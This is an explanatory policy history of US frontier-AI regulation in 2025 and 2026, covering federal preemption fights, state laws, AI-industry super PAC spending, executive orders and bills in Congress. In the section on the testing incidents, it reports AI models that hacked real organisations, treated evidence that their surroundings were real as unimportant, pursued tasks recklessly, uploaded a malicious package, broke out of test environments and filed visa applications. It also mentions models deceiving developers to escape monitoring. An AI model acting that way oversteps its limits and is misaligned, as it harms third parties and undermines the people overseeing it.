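The moratorium still met resistance from both parties. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Many of them were defending laws unrelated to frontier models. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate.

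Cruz offered Blackburn a five-year version with exemptions for laws of this kind. She agreed, then backed out and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for deletion once he had lost. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz thought the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck to it.

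### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then tried to do much the same without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump told federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for federal rules that might override state laws.

| Tool | Deadline | Progress by spring 2026 |
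|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 2026 | Joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March | Overdue in late April |
| Conditions that would deny some broadband money to the listed states | 11 March | Overdue in late April |
| Federal Trade Commission statement on state laws that make models alter truthful answers | 11 March | Overdue in late April |
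| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | No list, so no deadline yet |
| Proposal for a federal law | None | Four-page outline in March |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) noted that the agencies had hard assignments and a tight schedule, and that their policies would have to hold up in court. The broadband condition was potentially the most powerful tool because $21 billion was at stake, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In a letter dated 11 June and published by the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026), members of Congress were still asking for the guidance and called the delay unlawful.

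The first court case was over a 2024 Colorado law to prevent discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. The law had little to do with frontier models. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the suit two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups but allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity. A judge suspended enforcement after both sides, including Colorado's attorney general, asked for a delay (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*). Colorado then replaced the law with a new one that takes effect in January 2027 (McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*).

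So the order may have helped change one state's law, but no court had decided whether the federal government was right. The equal-protection argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which have no rules on discrimination. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, asked for the RAISE Act to be added to the list of targets, calling New York a "de facto national regulator" (S&P Global). A federal disclosure standard was the tool best suited to overriding such disclosure laws, but it is doubtful that Congress ever gave the FCC, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, power over AI models.

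### A race with China, or no time to wait for Congress

Supporters of a single federal rule cited the cost of complying with differing state laws and competition with China. Sam Altman told Cruz at a hearing in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 sets of rules. In his order, Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that state regulation stood in the way of winning it.

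The complaint about 50 sets of rules has some force for AI in general, since states passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025 alone. It is weaker for frontier models, because the three states that regulate them use nearly the same definitions. The argument about China depends on what a law requires. A rule that kept a finished model off the market for a year might make an American company lose its lead, but having to publish a safety framework would hardly do so. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal rule.

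Opponents of the ban on enforcing state AI laws thought that ten years was far too long for a technology moving this fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious and gave artificial general intelligence a 50% chance of arriving in the next five to ten years. If he was right, there was about an even chance that it would arrive while states were still forbidden to enforce their laws.

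Blackburn reached the same conclusion without a forecast, pointing out that Congress had failed to pass laws even on online privacy and deepfakes, while the states had acted. Anthropic held that Congress should override state laws only if it enacted stronger safeguards. In February 2026 the company warned that "the window to get policy right is closing" and that no federal framework was in sight (Anthropic, 2026). It also wanted to keep America ahead of its rivals, mainly through export controls on chips, so both sides appealed to the race with China.

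Short timelines are also used to argue for federal law. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, the government may have to intervene heavily, and only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional authority to do it. Building that capacity takes years, so the work should start now. I find this more persuasive than the complaint about 50 sets of rules, but it supports creating a competent federal regulator, which Congress can do without first cancelling state laws. Bullock himself wanted narrower preemption than the federal draft he was discussing.

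### How the sponsors changed their approach

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project joined them as a sponsor and later helped shape the Illinois Act. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for its third sponsor, became Encode's general counsel.

Encode also campaigned for the RAISE Act, but outside groups get no formal credit in New York, so it is harder to tell who wrote which clause.

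After Newsom's veto, the groups and their allies in the legislatures asked for less. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) compared the bills of mid-2025 and found they had moved from liability towards transparency. Newsom had less reason to veto SB 53, because it mostly required documents that the largest companies already published and its supporters could cite the report he had commissioned.

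This change won over very few legislators. SB 53 got exactly as many votes in the California Senate as SB 1047 had. Both bills had enough votes to pass, but the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

Supporters of such laws were also no longer relying on one Democratic state. In June 2025 Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced a bill in Michigan for developers that had spent at least $100 million on training in total and $5 million on a single model. It required published safety plans, whistleblower protection and, unlike SB 53, a yearly outside audit. Illinois adopted such an audit a year later. With bills in several states, supporters could try again elsewhere with a clause that had failed in California, and one veto could no longer end the campaign.

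### OpenAI's subpoenas

One evening in August 2025, while legislators were debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to Calvin's home. The subpoena was part of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in that case. OpenAI also subpoenaed several other nonprofit critics, including the Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

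Calvin made this public on X in October. He denied that Musk funded Encode, though he could see why OpenAI might ask. But the company had also demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused OpenAI of using an unrelated lawsuit to intimidate people campaigning for a bill to regulate it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to get involved in the case and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. OpenAI wanted to know why groups had sided with Musk and who was paying them. That was reasonable to ask, since Musk owned a competitor, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages to legislators about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

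Neither account settles what OpenAI intended. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, but even an unsuccessful subpoena costs a small nonprofit legal fees and may make its contacts more careful about what they write.

### Leading the Future and Public First

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. The first large one for AI, Leading the Future, began in August 2025, a month after the moratorium failed. It favors light regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale (NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*). The Leading the Future network announced in April 2026 that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

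Republican and Democratic strategists set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, is tied to three super PACs. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. By the end of June, Public First Action had raised over $80 million in total, and Anthropic gave it another $20 million in July (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

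Anthropic (2026) stated that nobody may use its $40 million to influence an election. This restriction matters less than it sounds, because a group whose policy work Anthropic funds can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Federal filings show that by 24 February, less than two weeks after Anthropic announced its first donation, Public First Action had given $2.65 million to a super PAC that was supporting Bores. That money may well have come from other donors, but Anthropic's donation made it easier for the group to give. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

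The filings show less about where Leading the Future's money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises reporting that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group says routing the money this way broke the disclosure rules.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, ran in 2026 for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its main target. By February it had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had spent $450,000 in response (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)). Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that in March each side produced a poll suggesting its own advertisements were working.

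Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, by 35.0% to 39.1%. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* puts spending at $8.15 million by Leading the Future and $19.26 million by pro-Bores groups with ties to Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records to calculate a lower total of $21.3 million, but counted only the two main networks. In both counts, the AI-linked groups supporting Bores spent more than those opposing him.

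A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million promoting Lasher, which brought outside spending on his side to about $18 million, close to the $19 million on Bores's side. Lasher was also the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Calvin, who supported him. The attacks gave Bores publicity and attracted donors, so they may have won him votes.

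In any case, Lasher's victory did little for light regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that he had been a co-sponsor too, and that he wanted a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, thought it wasn't crazy to argue that the industry should have backed Bores, according to an article republished by Encode AI.

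### The November elections

After the Bores race, the AI groups mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. According to NOTUS, Leading the Future had spent about $24 million up to the June primary. The two amounts total about a quarter of the $125 million it had planned to spend (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026)), but they exclude spending on any primaries held between June and November.

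*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that voters' anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress on 3 November. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had supported lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quoted Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

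That is too strong. Republicans did badly in general, so their defeats are weak evidence about the effect of AI money. Public First had itself promised $15 million to a dozen Republican members of Congress (Arizona Capitol Times (2026)). A high success rate would also have been weak evidence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White (2026)) shows how the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs could boast of winning 92% of their races. They had won all 74 in which their candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Most of the combined crypto and AI money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

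### Laws and votes since the spending began

Super PACs can also influence legislators they never advertise against. Bores warned that the spending against him would deter others from regulating AI, according to Newsday (2026). This can't be ruled out, because there is no record of bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce. But the Illinois House passed its bill with no votes against in May, during the campaign against Bores. In Illinois, crypto groups spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a legislator who had supported regulating both crypto and AI, but he won his primary and then a seat in Congress.

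Leading the Future's donors had wanted a friendlier Congress, but by December 2026 Congress had still not overridden the state laws. The Senate had voted against the moratorium before the super PACs existed, and much of the pressure to do so came from governors, attorneys general and child safety campaigners.

The influence of the bill sponsors is easier to trace, because it is in the text of the bills. New York and Illinois both borrowed from SB 53. Bullock found that some transparency provisions in the 2026 federal draft also came "almost verbatim" from the California law, which the draft would have overridden.

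## April to October 2026: Claude Mythos and the first federal frontier bills

Until April 2026 the Trump administration had dealt with frontier AI mainly by trying to stop states from regulating it. That month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not offer it to the public. By the end of July, Trump had signed an order on testing new models, the Commerce Department had in effect taken one off the market, and members of both parties had introduced a bill to audit the largest developers.

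### What Mythos and the testing incidents showed

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. It was the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network that the UK's AI Security Institute uses for tests, according to the institute's December report. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them.

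When opponents of SB 1047 called the dangers hypothetical, Wiener could answer only with expert opinions. Now the developer of Mythos was holding back its own model. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023, described Mythos as "a wakeup call" and said such capabilities were no longer theoretical (Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*).

Mythos had shown that a model could help people hack. Incidents disclosed from July to September showed that models could also break into real organisations that their developers had not meant them to attack. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic, Google and Meta reported intrusions by their own models. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them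 to the internet. The models' behaviour made this human error much worse. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

### The White House changes course

In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release. Trump was due to sign an order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the US was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday. He signed a version on 2 June, but Newsday could not establish how much of the text had changed.

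In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump still condemned "overly burdensome regulation", but he also acknowledged that advanced AI raised new national security concerns. Bullock describes senior officials talking about balancing innovation and safety, and even considering compulsory licences like those the Food and Drug Administration issues for medicines.

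On 12 June the Commerce Department went further than the order by using export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model released three days earlier. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime, set up in a hurry under powers that Congress never designed for AI, with no fair procedure for the company. He takes no position on whether the underlying vulnerability was serious enough to justify the decision, but argues that the government seemed to have no better tool available.

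### How the federal review of new models works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a review with these steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) tests models' hacking abilities against classified benchmarks, and its director decides which are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would count.
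3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

Trump called the review voluntary in the order and added that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the government could see a model well over a month before the public does. Some descriptions, including *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), say instead that the 30 days end with public release.

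Biden's order had used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations because officials needed to know which models to ask about. Trump's uses a capability threshold, which would also catch an efficiently trained model that stayed below 10^26. But the threshold is classified, so developers can't check whether their models meet it, and the benchmarks cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

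Before the order, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing unreleased models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that this process began under Biden. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment, which is true of the White House but not of the Commerce Department. The order mainly added a role for the NSA and the classified benchmarks.

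According to Goryachev's blog, the White House went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The companies could legally refuse to take part, but after the withdrawal of Fable 5 they knew the government might act against a model whose abilities surprised it.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, after the summer's incidents, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also told federal agencies to say "super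 intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to put the accord into practice. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice-chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrections.

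The Force met on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It ordered a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. One vice-chair, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other failures. The members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton may let the industry write its own safety standards through a new body (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

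*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the Force agreed with the six companies in early December. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

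The auditors would therefore start a year before Illinois first requires them. But Illinois has rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and published reports, while the pledges only require the companies to hire an auditor by 31 December and set no date for finishing the audit. The pledges also have no penalties of their own. Ferguson's FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one done.

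The government's testers at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have meanwhile lost some independence. Officials there have had to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). This also matters for the bills in Congress, because several depend on the Commerce Department to judge the evidence without political pressure.

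### The Great American AI Act

Two days after Trump signed his June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments before introducing a bill. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support the draft.

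The draft's definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk come largely from the state laws. The threshold is again 10^26 training operations, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. Unlike the state laws, the draft places no duties on developers with revenue of $50 million or less.

The federal draft would require large developers to be audited every six months by an independent verification organisation, a private auditor with a federal licence. Auditors in Illinois mainly check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but the federal auditors would also judge whether its precautions were adequate. CAISI could order extra audits after an incident or a major change to a model.

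The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found two notable changes to incident reporting in the draft. A critical safety incident would not have to cause actual harm, so a case like the Hugging Face hack might have counted, although it did not under California's SB 53. But the draft leaves out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, which is one of the few early warnings SB 53 covers.

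Fines could reach $1 million per day for each violation. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests this may be more lenient than the state laws, which do not clearly limit the total for one day. But it looks much stricter for a long violation. A company that went a year without a safety framework could owe $365 million, but might owe $1 million in California if a court counted a single violation.

Bullock thought the main advantage was that federal officials could write detailed rules. They could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which California can't do. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that he describes as cursory and general. Federal officials could also revoke a careless auditor's licence. He expects auditors in Illinois to compete to be the least trouble to the companies that pay them.

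He also found gaps. Employees would be protected if they reported a violation of federal law, but not if they reported a serious danger that broke no law. CAISI could punish a company for not hiring an auditor, but it was unclear whether it could punish one for ignoring an auditor's finding that its precautions were inadequate.

### How much state law would the draft override?

The bipartisan draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have enforced laws on the use of AI and general laws, such as those on fraud. According to Trahan's office, the draft would have blocked the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another on watermarks. The office called the frontier laws "federalized", and state attorneys general would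 have enforced the new federal standards (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

Bullock thought courts would override much more state law. No existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", but courts have usually interpreted similar wording by asking what a state law does in practice. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. By the same reasoning, courts might override a state law on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. Bullock thought they would almost certainly override Texas's ban on developing AI meant to produce child sexual abuse material.

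He was more worried that the draft would block future state laws. He thought state legislators would probably pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029 as the dangers became harder to deny. Although he considered the draft the best federal framework so far, he therefore judged it "net-negative as written".

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

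Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the federal approach, replied that the draft covered only development and left states free to regulate how people use AI. This fairly summarizes the sponsors' aim, but it doesn't answer Bullock's point that many rules about use can be met only during development. Bullock sided with the sponsors against the charge that the draft was weak. A House Democratic commission on AI had said the draft did not meet "the enormity of the moment", and he asked which other bill did.

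### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan gave way on some of this. On 23 July, with two more members from each party, they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It sorts developers of models above 10^26 operations into three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who develops such a model | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department |
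| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and development costs of $1 billion or more | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor to check that they follow it |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and development costs of $10 billion or more | Also have a licensed organisation judge every six months whether their precautions are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would oversee the system. The licensed organisation would send its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad report. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or deployment. No state law gives an official that power. However, King describes no remedy short of suspension, and most failures that an auditor finds will not pose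 an imminent catastrophic risk.

The preemption clause now covers state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and leaves most other laws in place. King writes that the clause affects new state rules, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reads it as also overriding existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. Even so, the change won over some critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, and Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

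The narrowing also removed a protection for workers. The June draft would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, but the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no such requirement.

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, answered the industry's usual complaint about regulatory burden by pointing to the spending tests, which spare start-ups. The tests do this well, but they also spare some large companies. King gives the example of a research company that spends over $10 billion before it sells anything. It would fail even the middle tier's revenue test, so it would only have to publish reports on its models and disclose incidents, and would not need a framework or an audit. King suggests that meeting either the spending test or the revenue test should be enough.

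King also criticizes the compute threshold, which the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 would have fallen below the threshold, so OpenAI would not have had to report on it. King proposes letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it, and adding capability benchmarks as a second trigger, much like the test that California's legislators cut from SB 1047.

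### Powers to stop a model

Also on 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence, could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)).

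The first half of this resembles the shutdown duty in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The second half is new, because under SB 1047 only a court could have ordered a company to stop. A shutdown switch would be useful against an agent running on its developer's servers, as in the summer's incidents, but would do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

In the Senate, the majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill by September but had not published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on information from aides, that developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also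 override state laws.

The senators were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had led the Senate's 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, so his willingness to discuss a duty of care and a power to block releases was a considerable change.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

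On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Hashim, who considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, objects mainly to these features:

- Outside evaluators would assess developers, but they would certify themselves, without a licence or official standards.
- The Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.
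- State courts and legislatures could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe, so any stronger rule would need a new law.

Calvin pointed out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but not how releasing it might harm the public. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

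Anthropic's demand for a judge is understandable after officials removed Fable 5 from the market in June without a hearing. It also addresses Bullock's complaint about the lack of a fair procedure. But the Senate negotiators' reported approach would protect companies too, by letting them appeal after the government acts. Anthropic's version would keep the model available while the government makes its case, which is the wrong order if the danger is imminent.

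The lack of licensing in Anthropic's draft is harder to defend. In 2023 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete but the government licenses them and sets their goals. The FRONTIER Act follows that model fairly closely. Anthropic's draft lets evaluators compete without a licence, and Bullock predicted that they would do so by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

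Hashim says the draft's provisions on company security, escapes from test environments and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said after the leak that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

### Did lawmakers cite forecasts or incidents?

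*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, gives each of the six sponsors' reasons for the bill. Only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an incident. She said that "just this week" an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment, presumably a reference to OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Obernolte and Trahan said that AI was advancing and becoming more capable. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted Congress to act "before this technology outruns us". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, spoke of a "four-alarm fire" but also of models that "could have the power" to cause serious harm. Franklin talked only about sparing small companies.

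None of them gave a date or a probability, or mentioned AI timelines. They expected models to keep improving, much as Wiener had in 2024, but they could now point to a dangerous model that already existed. Mythos seems to have mattered more than the incidents at this stage. Trahan joined the talks because of it, and the sponsors had published most of the FRONTIER Act's main ideas about seven weeks before Houchin's incident.

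The incidents had a clearer effect on the executive branch, which signed its accord after a summer of them and issued its first warning to companies over a batch of visa applications. In the Senate, Cruz said he was working on biological and nuclear threats, which had played no part in Mythos or the break-ins. Anthropic's bill was the least adaptable, although the company had made the most explicit forecast. Clark had recently said full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, but under his company's draft Congress would have had to pass another law to respond.

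## September to December 2026: Bills on superintelligence and self-improving AI

In early September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that the technology they worked on might threaten human survival. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.

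Members of Congress mostly used the warnings to promote bills they had already written. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Ted Lieu was publicly pushing his kill switch bill again, and that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte were doing the same for the FRONTIER Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their 2025 bill to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI, arguing that the summer's break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do.

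The senators' bill had mentioned superintelligence a year before the warnings. Under the text on congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence or escape human control, and would propose ways to prevent or manage this, "including potential nationalization". The bill requires only advice on the subject, and a recommendation for permanent rules would be due within 360 days of enactment.

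Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years and thought it fair to ask whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". He wanted a law requiring independent monitors to work inside AI companies.

On 16 September a coalition sent the Senate a letter listing its minimum demands, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies, and two of SB 1047's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to check every developer, and states to keep the right to go further. California, New York and Illinois let companies write their own safety frameworks, so the coalition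 was asking for much more than any state had enacted.

President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing before its six-week recess. Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week, but a month later they still seemed far from a deal.

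### The Sanders bill

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, is Sanders's partner on the bill in the House. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, described the ban as radical but gaining support.

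Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Officials could test a finished system against that description, but by then the ban would have failed. They would have to stop the project before anyone could show that it would succeed. Scaling laws don't help much, because they predict a model's average error rather than its abilities.

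It is also hard to decide how broad the superiority must be. Claude has already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which human experts had failed to do for more than 160 years. If outdoing experts in one field were enough, the ban might cover models already in use. If a system had to outdo them in every field, a company could legally build one that was superhuman at AI research but poor at plumbing or diplomacy, and use it to design the banned system.

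In practice, officials would have to regulate a precursor to superintelligence, such as an amount of training compute, a score on tests of AI research, or the point at which people stop directing the research. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with a similar problem by pairing a capability-based definition with an interim compute threshold. But once officials must approve every project that might lead to superintelligence, the ban becomes a licensing system for frontier models. How strict it is would depend on how wide a safety margin the new department chose.

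### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

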